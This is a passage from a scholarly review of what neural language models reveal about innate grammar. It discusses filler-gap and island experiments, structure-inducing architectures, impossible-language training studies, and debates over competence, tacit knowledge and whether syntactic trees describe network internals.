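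This test is hard partly because "annoy you" is a very common phrase, which has nothing to do with gaps. The second test therefore requires only that Δ be larger after "who" than in a matching sentence with "that" and no gaps before the verb. For example, if "you" has a surprisal of 3 and "soon" has 9 after "who", Δ is −6. If the values after "that" are 2 and 11, Δ is −9, so the model fails the first test but passes the second. GPT-3 and GPT-J, which were trained on the equivalent of thousands of years of speech, did well on the second test. Models trained on Wikipedia text equivalent to about eight years of speech did much worse.

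A poor score could mean that the network is a poor learner. To test this, Lan and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on the Wikipedia text with 200 artificial examples added.

| Construction and test | Wikipedia only (%) | With added examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, first test | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps, second test | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across-the-board movement, first test | 13.7 | 35.8 |
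| Across-the-board movement, second test | 56.7 | 97.2 |

Lan and colleagues infer that the network could learn the constructions but that the original text lacked the evidence. If people know the constructions despite that lack, they must bring something innate to learning them. Lan and colleagues rightly call this conclusion tentative, since they trained only one network on the enriched text. The added sentences also resembled the test sentences. Their structures differed, but half of the added sentences began with "I know who" and ended with a gap and a time word such as "soon". A network could pass the second test by learning that "who" makes "soon" more likely anywhere later in the sentence, a possibility they acknowledge and set aside. They also leave open whether the innate contribution would have to be specific to language.

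Behavioural tests like these cannot show whether a model that succeeds has one general mechanism or several narrow ones. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked inside a small transformer at 19 points during its training on the BabyLM corpus. At each point they used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes whether a filler is present, separately for questions ("What did the student read?") and for topicalisation ("The book, the author read"). They then tested each direction on the other construction, measuring its effect by the same log change in odds that Boguraev and colleagues used.

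For questions, the score rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. The directions also transferred between constructions. After 100 million tokens, the topicalisation direction scored 7.8 on questions, and the question direction scored 6.2 on topicalisation. Desai and Nair had predicted that the question direction would transfer better, since questions are common in speech to children and topicalisation is almost absent. They suggest that the network can develop a specialised code for a construction with plenty of examples, but has to rely on something more general for a rare one. The difference in transfer disappeared with further training.

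A small network can therefore develop a partly shared mechanism from a modest amount of text, as the larger Pythia models did from far more. Desai and Nair give more weight to the timing. Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, while the network showed no strong effect until it had trained on about 50 million tokens. A child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year would have heard roughly 3 to 10 million by that age. They conclude that models of acquisition need language-specific biases.

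The evidence for that last step is thin. A score of 3 means the intervention changed the odds by a factor of 20, and Desai and Nair call this weak only by comparison with scores from the Pythia models. No one knows what score would correspond to an 18-month-old's looking times. The network was also trained on text without sight or sound, so by Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning, its slowness could come from any of the things it lacked. Above all, Desai and Nair did not train a network with a language-specific bias to see whether it learned faster.

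### Building in a hierarchy

Other researchers have built such biases into networks. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) compared three architectures that must construct some hierarchical analysis of each sentence to predict its words. The networks are trained without correct trees, and the only built-in assumption is that sentences have hierarchical structure, which makes these networks a fair test of a weak form of nativism.

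Arps and colleagues trained each architecture three times on about 100 million tokens of English, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. The three runs produced noticeably different trees. In StructFormer, which links words to heads, 48.2% of words took the previous word as their head in one run and 31.6% in another. GPST, which groups words into phrases, produced trees with a similarity of 16.4 to a simple left-branching pattern in one run and 39.8 in another, on a scale where 100 means identical. Neither StructFormer nor the third architecture, UDGN, came close to the trees of a conventional parser. GPST came closer, but its score was only about 40.

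The built-in structure did not improve grammatical judgement overall either. An ordinary transformer of similar size scored 76.3% on BLiMP, ahead of StructFormer (73.5%), GPST (72.4%) and UDGN (69.8%). GPST did slightly better than the transformer on subject-verb agreement and clearly better on artificial languages made of nested brackets, where it handled long distances best. So a built-in tendency to build trees helps when the data consist almost entirely of nesting. In English, neither that tendency nor learning to predict words determines which trees to build.

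Universal grammar is supposed to constrain the choice of trees much more tightly than this. Yang and colleagues tried a stronger bias along with two weaker ones, training each network on 10 million words:

- A "tree-planted" transformer learned to direct its attention to words that were close in a dependency tree from an automatic parser.
- A second network trained on nested brackets before it saw any English.
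- A third had a limited memory at first. When it looked back d words during pass t through the text, the program subtracted 0.6ᵗd from the attention score.

With the third bias, the penalty for looking back five words is 3 points at t = 1 and only 0.03 at t = 10, so the network starts with nearby words and gradually gains access to distant ones. This reflects the idea that a short memory helps children by keeping them from being overwhelmed by whole sentences.

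The tree-planted network did best on BLiMP and two similar tests, followed by the networks with the memory limit. On the four phenomena from the nativist literature, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Tree-planting improved results on binding and yes-no questions but not on islands. Results on islands improved most when Yang and colleagues combined the bracket training with the memory limit. None of these biases produced anything like a child's progress on all four phenomena.

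Nativists can reply that these are crude stand-ins for universal grammar, and Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each. But the results make it harder to infer an innate grammar from a network's slow learning. If adding knowledge of syntax does not reliably close the gap, the gap is weak evidence that a lack of such knowledge caused it.

### Languages that people could not learn

Nativists also object that networks learn too much. Chomsky and the neuroscientist Andrea Moro, among others, argue that people can't naturally acquire certain conceivable languages, such as one that forms questions by reversing the sentence's word order. A network that learns those languages as easily as English would have very different biases from ours.

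In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others had rules that depended on counting. Throughout training, GPT-2 predicted real English better than the altered versions. They took this as a sign that a network with no innate grammar can still learn human-like languages more easily than others.

The comparison is more informative than it may seem. If an alteration is reversible, the altered text f(X) contains exactly as much information as the original text X:

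H(f(X)) = H(X).

A perfect predictor with unlimited memory would therefore do equally well on both. If a real network does better on one, the difference must come from the network and its training.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with more languages and got a different answer. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and applied six alterations to each. To compare a real language with its altered version, they averaged the difference in prediction error over the course of training,

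(1/N) Σᵢ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ),

where Bᵢ is the error on the real language at checkpoint i and Mᵢ is the error on the altered one. A negative value means that the real language was easier.

| | Kallini and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | English and eight others |
| Tokenizer | Already trained | Splits text at spaces |
| Gradual increase in the learning rate at the start | Yes | No |
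| Counting rule | Moves a marker of verb agreement | Puts a marker three tokens after every verb |
| Result | Real English consistently easier | Real language easier in 28 of 54 comparisons |

Twenty-eight out of 54 is about what chance would produce. The real language was easier in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring words throughout the sentence, but in only two of nine when it reversed the whole sentence or exchanged its first and third words. Prediction error also varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. GPT-2's error was higher on Russian and Italian than on any altered version of the other seven languages.

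Ziv and colleagues admit that the differences in training could explain why their results differ from Kallini's, but reply that a sound method's results should not depend on such settings. This is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-2 shares human biases, but their own negative result also has weaknesses. Swapping two words at the start of a sentence leaves most of the text unchanged, so even a strongly biased learner might show little difference. Full reversal keeps the words of every phrase together and only mirrors the tree, as Ziv and colleagues partly concede when they say that it does not directly conflict with hierarchy. Counting negative differences also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and in most of their comparisons the two curves are almost identical.

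The linguist Tim Hunter has raised a more basic problem, which is that Kallini and colleagues did not compare a rule that counts words with a rule that refers to phrases. Ziv and colleagues do not seem to make this comparison either, since they compare a marker three tokens after the verb with one directly after it. A better experiment would use two artificial languages that differ only in whether the marker comes after three words or after the next phrase. Until someone runs it on several languages, the evidence supports at most the claim that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when neighbouring words are predictable, which is much weaker than the claim that it learns hierarchical rules more easily.

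### General biases and their origins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement points out a tension in using neural networks to argue against nativism. The networks must have no biases specific to language if they are to show that learning a grammar requires no innate language faculty. But to be plausible models of human learners, they must also learn human-like languages more easily than impossible ones, which requires biases that favour human-like languages.

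One proposed explanation is that these are general biases that affect language learning. A learner that prefers compact descriptions would favour hierarchical grammars whenever they describe its input most compactly, as Ahuja and colleagues found. A learner that relies on nearby context would have trouble with shuffled sentences. Neither bias is defined in terms of nouns or clauses. Even a direct preference for hierarchy might not be specific to language, since people also use hierarchical structures in music and in sorting things into categories, as Warstadt and Bowman note.

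In a 2024 paper, Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt object that there is no such thing as a general learner. They argue that language models have gone through two kinds of optimisation. Engineers first tried many designs and kept those that worked, somewhat as natural selection does with a species. Training then adjusts the weights of a single network. For decades, language was one of the main things the designs had to work on. The transformer began as a system for translation, and its attention mechanism makes it easy to connect words that are far apart. A preference for the sorts of dependencies found in human languages could therefore have entered the design without anyone intending it.

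This objection weakens any argument that assumes transformers are neutral, but it does not show that they have an innate grammar. Selection for success with language can favour abilities that are useful elsewhere, and the same architecture works well on images and protein sequences. The experiments with ambiguous data also count against a built-in preference for hierarchy, since transformers often follow the word-order rule when their task is to convert one sentence into another. A strong built-in bias towards grammatical structure should not disappear so easily when the task changes.

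A network can also fail at one of the two aims and still serve the other. If Ziv and colleagues are right that GPT-2 has no preference for human languages, it would be a poor model of why languages resemble one another. But any grammar it learned from a child-sized amount of text would be better evidence of learnability, because a helpful bias could not explain the success. So far, networks without a language-specific bias have learned a good deal about islands, binding and filler-gap dependencies from tens of millions of words, but they still have trouble with the yes-no questions that Chomsky used to introduce the argument.

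## Whether explanation by an innate faculty carries over to trained networks

Researchers who argue about language models and nativism mostly draw conclusions about people from networks. If a network can learn binding or islands without a language faculty, perhaps a child could too. Researchers make the opposite inference when they say that a language model represents a syntax tree or has grammatical competence, because they are applying to a network a theory that linguists built for people. Either inference can be sound when the other is not. A network might contain the structures that linguists describe even if the way it learned English reveals nothing about children. Its success might also refute a claim about what children need, even if it works in a way that no linguist has described.

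Interpretability depends on the inference from linguistic theory to networks. The debate about people matters to it only where that debate supplies a premise.

### Four parts of the explanation

An innate-faculty explanation of why English speakers say "The keys to the cabinet rattle" has four parts, and one can accept some without the others.

| Part | What it explains in people | What might play the same role in a network |
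|---|---|---|
| Structural descriptions | Why "rattle" goes with "keys", and what the sentence means | Relations among activations that match a tree |
| Competence and performance | Why speech departs from what the speaker knows | A stored regularity, as against the probabilities at the output |
| Initial state | Why children who hear different sentences end up with similar grammars | The architecture, the training procedure and the starting weights |
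| Dedicated faculty | What makes one grammar true of a speaker, and not another that yields the same sentences | Components that carry out the grammar's rules |

A nativist account connects these parts. The faculty starts in the initial state, experience turns it into an I-language, the I-language assigns structural descriptions, and other mental systems turn those descriptions into speech.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, sort the participants in the debate into three camps. Insulationists think language models are irrelevant to human language, eliminativists think they can replace linguistic theories, and conciliationists use them to test and refine those theories. These labels suit the debate about people but are less helpful for questions about the networks themselves, because an insulationist could still find syntactic trees in a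 network.

### Probability and hierarchy

In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) entirely reject the comparison between language models and human language. They describe human language as a system in the mind that recursively builds hierarchical structures, and language models as probabilistic analyses of "flattened" strings of words. They place the models in a tradition that began in 1913, when the mathematician Andrei Markov analysed how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

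A system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Suppose that a noun phrase is a bare noun with probability 0.7, and a noun followed by a preposition and another noun phrase with probability 0.3. This rule gives every phrase a tree, and because it can apply to its own output, there is no longest phrase. Phrases like "keys" have a total probability of 0.7, phrases like "keys to cabinets" have 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and phrases like "keys to cabinets in kitchens" have 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.

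The paper by Bolhuis and colleagues is a commentary on *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which argues that language models give linguists good reason to rethink some linguistic theory but do not replace it. In their reply to the commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald cite probabilistic grammars like the one above. They use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the inference that a system trained on strings can represent only strings. Children learn from a stream of sound, but nobody infers from this that they can represent only sound.

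This reply removes an objection of principle, but it doesn't show that any particular network has structural descriptions. The evidence for that comes from interventions, such as the ones that moved an adjective from one noun to another.

### What text leaves out

In *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, Dupre (2021) raises a more careful objection to the hope that researchers could settle disputes between linguists by looking inside networks. One such dispute concerns sentences like "Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly". Mikhail does both the wanting and the reading in the first, but only the reading in the second. Generative linguists traditionally say that "read" has a silent pronoun as its subject in the first sentence, and that in the second, "Mikhail" starts out as the subject of "read" and moves to the front. In 1999, Norbert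 Hornstein argued that both sentences involve movement. A researcher could check whether a network processes the two alike, but Dupre doubts that we would learn much about people from the answer, because networks and people probably do the task differently.

If Dupre is right about that, the inference from linguistic theory to networks is also doubtful, because a grammar that correctly describes people would probably misdescribe the network.

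One can put the reasoning in terms of probability. Suppose that a speaker's grammar produces a structure t, and that other mental systems turn t into a string of words s. The probability of the string is then

P(s) = Σₜ P(t) P(s | t).

Training pushes a language model towards the total on the left, but many combinations of structures and conversions give that same total. The combination that is easiest for a network to learn may not be the one in speakers' heads. In the 2026 supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dupre adds that text also reflects writers' beliefs, intentions and communicative needs, so there is no particular reason to expect a compact model of text to isolate the grammar.

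Dupre gives examples of mismatches between grammar and text in both directions. In "The team that the millionaire bought lost", mainstream generative theory posits two copies of "the team", one pronounced and one silent after "bought". Many generative linguists also think that every subject starts inside the verb phrase and moves out. Neither the silent copy nor the movement is visible in the text. Conversely, people write things that the grammar may not generate but that a language model has to predict like any other text, such as "Alejandro said what?" and "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier". Dupre suggests that speakers learn such patterns whole, as exceptions, since a grammar that covered them would be more complicated and its development and evolution harder to explain.

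Dupre says the conclusion holds to the extent that mainstream generative grammar is right. Other theories, including Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar and construction grammar, stay much closer to the observable sentence. So do the dependency trees that probes recover, which contain no silent copies. Dupre's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that a network links "rattle" to "keys". Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, goes further and says that the structural probe's success conflicts with Dupre's doubts about recovering hierarchy from text. This inference is hasty, because Dupre allows that a network could recover the right structures and denies only that we should expect it to.

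An experimenter could also look for a silent copy. If a network had a second representation of "the team" at "bought", altering that representation should change the network's answers about what the millionaire bought but not its answers about who lost.

Futrell and Mahowald expect more agreement between networks and people than Dupre does. They rely on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder problems have fewer solutions, so systems that solve the same hard problem should resemble each other. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, and programmers know scores of ways to do it. Recognising objects is harder, and a network that engineers built to do it developed edge detectors and later stages much like those in the primate visual system. Dupre compares the case to flight, which birds and aeroplanes achieve by different means. Philip Resnik, one of the commentators,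 mentions sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from studying sharks. Their reply gives a good reason to study networks, but it doesn't support the expectation that networks will resemble people.

The principle also applies only to problems that networks and people both face, such as finding the subject of a verb. Only the human faculty had to evolve in a brain, so there is no special reason to expect a network to contain a structure that linguists posit partly to make that evolution easier to explain.

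### Correctness and likelihood

A speaker who accidentally says "the keys to the cabinet rattles" makes an error of performance, not of competence. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, critics such as Dupre and the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argue that language models do not capture this distinction. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) quotes a related complaint from Fox and Katzir's 2024 paper, that the models do not separate correctness from likelihood.

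The probability a model assigns to a string depends on both its grammaticality and how common its words are. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

They answer that human data have the same problem. Word frequency, length, memory limits and plausibility affect how people read, understand and judge sentences, including the judgements linguists base their theories on. Linguists control for these factors with minimal pairs, and the same method works for networks.

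This is a good answer about method, because it shows how a researcher can separate grammar from other influences on a network's output, but it does not show that anything inside the network separates them. Generative linguists treat the grammar and the memory that limits its use as different systems in the mind, whereas in a network the same weights may encode grammar, word frequency and facts about the world.

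A few findings suggest that grammatical knowledge in a network is partly separate from its use. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, two units nearly always held the correct grammatical number even when the network predicted the wrong verb, which resembles knowledge that the network did not use. In other cases, such as the effect of animacy on filler-gap directions, the two are hard to distinguish. The distinction may hold for some constructions in a network and not for others.

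Direct questions about grammar are an unreliable test of a model, and they can confuse people too. Murphy and colleagues asked models to suppose that "glart" is both a noun for a kind of alien creature and a verb meaning "to please", then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer. They add that a model may answer questions about grammar using a different system from the one that produces its ordinary text.

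Borchmann would drop the notion of competence altogether. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write. For Mańczak, rules are frequent patterns and exceptions are rare ones, and an error that gets frequent enough becomes a new norm. This view suits a system that learns from text and fits the finding that frequency affects how filler-gap directions transfer between constructions.

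However, one has to decide which patterns to count. "Agree with the nearest noun" describes a very frequent pattern in English, but networks that succeed on sentences with attractors do not follow it. Describing the pattern they do follow requires mentioning subjects or something equivalent, which brings back part of the grammar that Borchmann wanted to do without.

### Limits and preferences at the start

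A network, like a child, has an initial state. Grindrod quotes the computational linguist Marco Baroni, who proposes treating an untrained architecture as a theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and the trained network as one grammar from that space.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a large network's hypothesis space excludes very little. Futrell and Mahowald explain that statisticians used to expect a learner with too many possible hypotheses to memorise its data and generalise badly. Large neural networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they often generalise better than smaller ones. The usual explanation is that they also have a stronger preference for simple hypotheses. Their inductive bias consists mostly of preferences among the hypotheses they can represent, rather than limits on what they can represent.

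Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. For two rules h₁ and h₂ and data D,

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

Let h₁ be the structural rule for questions and h₂ the word-order rule. If the data fit both equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the learner keeps its initial preference, say 4 to 1 for the structural rule. One sentence that is ten times as probable under the word-order rule would change those odds to 4 to 10. A strict universal grammar would give the word-order rule a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data could then make the learner adopt it.

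A generative theory can also take this softer form. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026), another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues used Optimality Theory, a generative framework, to define a range of possible syllable patterns. They trained a network on many artificial languages from this range to prepare it to learn others of the same kind, a technique called meta-learning. The network then learned new patterns from 100 examples, where standard networks needed 20,000, and it handled words longer than any it had seen. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only from far more data, so McCoy describes those languages as improbable for the network rather than impossible.

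McCoy suggests two ways to understand the result. The network may combine ideas from generative and usage-based linguistics, or it may have two correct descriptions at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it uses. In those terms, the generative theory, with its absolute distinctions, would describe what the network computes, and the gradual behaviour of the weights would be part of the procedure.

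The experiment proves that a network's initial state can explain what it learns. It isn't direct evidence about ordinary language models, because the researchers built the theory into this one. McCoy thinks ordinary models might acquire similar biases from their architecture, or from highly structured training data such as computer code, but leaves the question open. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is worth testing, and say that finding such formal structures would be a striking victory for generative linguistics. Until then, they think the models' success favours the tradition of modelling language from the contexts in which words occur, since the models grew out of it. The models' origins don't settle what the networks contain, though they may be a fair basis for assigning credit between schools of linguistics.

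McCoy's example also shows that an initial state need not be innate. The network learned its initial bias from earlier languages. Already having that bias explains why it learns the next language quickly, regardless of how the bias arose. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, make a related argument about ordinary architectures, which engineers selected because they worked.

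Ordinary language models may not even show the convergence that universal grammar was meant to explain. The similarity of children's grammars is striking because each child hears a different and fairly small sample of language. Large language models train on enormous collections of text that probably overlap heavily, so shared data could explain much of their similarity. When Arps and colleagues trained tree-building networks on the same corpus and changed only the starting weights and the order of the text, the networks built noticeably different trees.

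Bolhuis and colleagues make two further objections to comparing the initial states of networks and children. One is that children go through stages in which they use structures absent from adult speech, which suggests that the structures originate in the child. But networks that form questions by moving the wrong auxiliary also produce sentences unlike any in their training text. Such errors show that the learner has a bias, but that bias need not be a language faculty.

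The other objection is that networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Training experiments have given conflicting results on this, and Futrell and Mahowald question whether people would pass the same test. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that a brain network involving Broca's area responds differently to impossible languages. Both readings can be right, because people may learn such rules without using the system that handles ordinary grammar. The closest test for a language model would therefore be to check whether it uses different components for rules based on counting words and rules based on phrases.

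### What makes one grammar true of a network

Two grammars can generate the same sentences by different rules. On Chomsky's view, the state of the speaker's language faculty determines which one is correct. Dupre similarly says that engineers are content with any function that produces acceptable text, while linguists want the particular one that speakers compute. If a network has no language faculty, it may seem that nothing could make one grammar rather than another true of it.

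People do seem to have brain areas that specialise in language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, describes a network of areas that supports language processing but not logical or social reasoning. The paper associates this network with formal competence, the ability to get the form of language right, rather than functional competence, the ability to use language to achieve things in the world. Both are abilities, so this distinction differs from Chomsky's.

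Nothing found so far in a language model is as clearly specialised. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units that respond to several kinds of agreement but none that respond to every grammatical contrast. The three attention heads that link fillers to gaps in a Pythia model also help with other constructions. It is unclear what "dedicated to language" would mean for a system trained only on text. It would be most useful to compare components that handle grammar with components that handle arithmetic or facts expressed in grammatical sentences.

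A grammar could still be true of a network that has no dedicated faculty. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, Davies holds that a system tacitly knows a rule if a single state is the common cause of everything the rule covers. For example, two networks might both choose the right form of ten verbs after ten plural nouns, but one uses a single state for "plural subject" in all 100 combinations, while the other stores each combination separately. Their outputs would be identical, but altering the shared state would change the verb in all 100 cases, while altering one stored combination would change it in only one.

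Researchers can make this kind of comparison by intervening on a network. When Hao and Linzen changed a few directions that encode grammatical number in BERT, it chose the wrong verb form in most of their test sentences, which suggests that its choices have a common cause rather than coming from a long list of separate cases. Davies's condition doesn't require the common cause to be innate or specific to language.

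Futrell and Mahowald accept a weaker condition. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a high-level regularity that is explanatory even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, but few have ever had the thought, so each of them is unlikely to have a separate brain state for it. Similarly, a grammar could be true of a network even if no single mechanism in the network corresponds to it.

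Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman object that this reverses how real patterns work. In Conway's Game of Life, a standard example, simple rules for individual cells produce complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a simple theory to describe a complicated mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison, because the brain processes underlying them are notoriously complicated.

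They are probably right that a useful description need not match a neat circuit. But if two grammars predict the same behaviour, they describe the same pattern, so this standard cannot select one of them, as the faculty did in the original explanation. Davies's condition can, if researchers can find the relevant states. Futrell and Mahowald are less confident about this than Millière, who expects interpretability to show in detail which algorithms networks use, but all three regard causal interventions as the most promising method.

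### Putting the network in the grammar's place

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi thinks that language models should replace generative theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, his argument is that the models make so few grammatical errors that they are the best theory of language available, if we judge theories by their predictions. On this view, linguists should stop assuming that grammatical knowledge is innate and that syntax is sharply separate from meaning. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything argue similarly that language models predict people's judgements about which verbs can take which objects better than traditional theories do.

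Critics answer that predicting something accurately does not amount to explaining it. Jordan Kodner and colleagues compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately by adding circles to circles but did not explain why planets move as they do. Critics also argue that a large enough neural network can approximate any function, so its success with language is unsurprising. Piantadosi and Baroni reply that some architectures handle language much better than others that are just as flexible in principle, and that this difference is informative.

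Even if Piantadosi's proposal is right about people, it does not explain networks. Calling a language model the best theory of English does not explain why the model gives "rattle" a higher probability than "rattles". The theory would have billions of parameters, and researchers would still need probes and interventions to find out which of them matter for agreement, and why.

### Explaining networks in their own terms

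Another option is to drop the linguists' descriptions without treating the network as a theory. Buder-Gröndahl leans this way, since he suspects that networks may need their own explanatory terms. Kulmizev and Nivre are less radical. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, they point out that a syntax tree is a theorist's product, not data. Converting trees from one theory to another usually loses something, so a result that depends on one kind of tree is only as good as the theory behind it. They prefer methods that do not presuppose a particular kind of tree, but they would keep the others because some questions cannot be answered without them.

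They also separate three questions that researchers often run together: whether a network does learn some aspect of syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to. One clear success proves that a network can learn something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. The early conclusion that word prediction could not teach agreement was wrong because it relied on failures.

Whether networks need syntax is the hardest question, and it provides the best argument for new terms. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models on text with scrambled word order, then fine-tuned them on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. The models did almost as well as models trained on normal text, which might suggest that networks do not use syntax in the way linguists assume people do.

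Kulmizev and Nivre resist this conclusion. Many of the tasks contain shortcuts, such as words shared by both sentences in a pair, so a model may succeed without understanding the sentences. Word order is also only one of the coding properties that signal structure. A reader can work out who does what in "chases the cats the dog" because "chases" agrees only with "the dog". The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about probes, since a popular probe could still recover dependency trees fairly accurately from the models trained on scrambled text.

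Futrell and Mahowald doubt that a new vocabulary would remain distinct from that of linguistic theory. They argue that anyone who wants to understand how a network handles language will have to use the theory's concepts or reinvent them. They fear the alternative view, which they find among AI researchers, that complex behaviour is too complicated for people to explain.

The results so far support them in part. Methods that avoid linguists' labels have mostly found familiar categories, or patterns that could reflect poor measurement. But some results do not fit the standard categories well, such as the effect of animacy on filler-gap dependencies and the overlap between features for masculine gender and singular number. So it makes sense to start from linguists' descriptions and revise them where interventions show that a network groups sentences differently.

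### Public English and possible learners

Some philosophers think the debate is mistaken about what language models are models of. Grindrod argues that they model E-language, the public language of a community, rather than any speaker's competence. On this view, the gap between competence and performance is not a problem, because a model of public English is supposed to reflect what people actually write. Grindrod treats the network as a stand-in for the language, much like a scale model of a bridge, and linguists still have to develop a theory of the language by studying the network.

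Chomsky dismisses E-languages as artificial objects with arbitrary boundaries. Grindrod answers that economists study wages in the North of England without a sharp definition of the region. Ruyant disagrees with Grindrod on other grounds, arguing that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic products that the models' makers construct. That seems a better description of a commercial chatbot, which a company has trained further to give the answers it wants, than of a small model trained on an ordinary corpus.

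Treating a network as a model of public English lets us judge its errors without assuming a language faculty. If English has conventions about agreement, a network that prefers "rattles" after "the keys to the cabinet" gets English wrong. But a network could match public English closely and still use methods that no grammar describes, so its success doesn't show how it works internally.

Suzuki and Sugawara instead treat language models as evidence about what is possible. They compare these models to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters sit on a grid and a counter moves if fewer than perhaps a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid becomes segregated even though this threshold is low. This weakens the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it does not show how any real city became divided. A network that learns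 a grammatical pattern without an innate constraint can similarly weaken the belief that the constraint is necessary.

Suzuki and Sugawara set stricter conditions for a model to explain how people use language. It must take the same kind of input as people, predict their behaviour broadly, and have internal structure that corresponds to the brain's at a suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current models fall short.

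Their distinction has a different consequence when we want to explain the network itself. An algorithm that builds a tree and then picks the verb shows how a network *could* choose "rattle". Interpretability researchers want to know how it does choose, and unlike most brain researchers, they can change any part of the system to find out.

### Trees without a language faculty

Giving up the innate faculty would not by itself undermine tree-based descriptions, because much of the evidence for them does not depend on it. For example, the phrase "old men and women" can mean that only the men are old or that the women are old too. None of its words is ambiguous, so the difference must lie in how they combine. Kulmizev and Nivre cite such ambiguities as the most obvious evidence for hierarchical structure, and the argument does not depend on what children are born with.

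Other evidence does depend on an innate language faculty. Dupre points out that linguists may reject an analysis because it resembles nothing in other languages, or because no child could learn it and nothing suggests how it could be innate. These are good reasons if every speaker has the same biological endowment, but most such reasons don't carry over to a network.

| Evidence for a structural description | Why it counts for people | Whether it counts for a network |
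|---|---|---|
| A phrase has two meanings but no ambiguous word | Each meaning needs its own structure | Yes, if the network's later predictions depend on which meaning the context favours |
| A verb agrees with a distant noun and ignores a nearer one | Agreement follows structure | Yes, and interventions can test it |
| The same analysis works for other languages | All speakers share one faculty | Only if the network uses shared components for those languages |
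| Children could learn it from what they hear | Children evidently learn their language | No, because the network learns from different and usually much larger data |
| It is simple enough to have evolved | The faculty has a biological history | No |

The link between "keys" and "rattle" rests on the kinds of evidence in the first two rows, so it does not depend on the innateness premise. Silent copies, and the decision to treat "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier" as an exception outside the grammar, depend more heavily on the last three rows. Applying either to a network would require new evidence from experiments on the network itself. Dropping innateness therefore somewhat weakens the case for the more abstract parts of generative theory, but it removes only one explanation of where ordinary phrases and dependencies come from.

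Agreement tests show that a network connects verbs to their subjects, but they do not justify every link in a syntactic tree. For example, they do not show whether the network attaches "cabinet" to "keys" or to "to" in "the keys to the cabinet". Annotation schemes can differ on such links and still fit the same behaviour, so researchers have to test each kind of attachment separately.

The origin of the trees also needs a different explanation, and another experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, which Futrell and Mahowald describe, suggests one. The researchers trained language models on English-like text in which every subject stood directly next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets", but never a sentence like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". A rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would have fitted all of this text, but the models still preferred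 "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinets". Futrell and Mahowald connect this group's findings to Bayesian learning from indirect evidence, by which sentences that keep every subject next to its verb can still favour the grammar that handles sentences that separate them.
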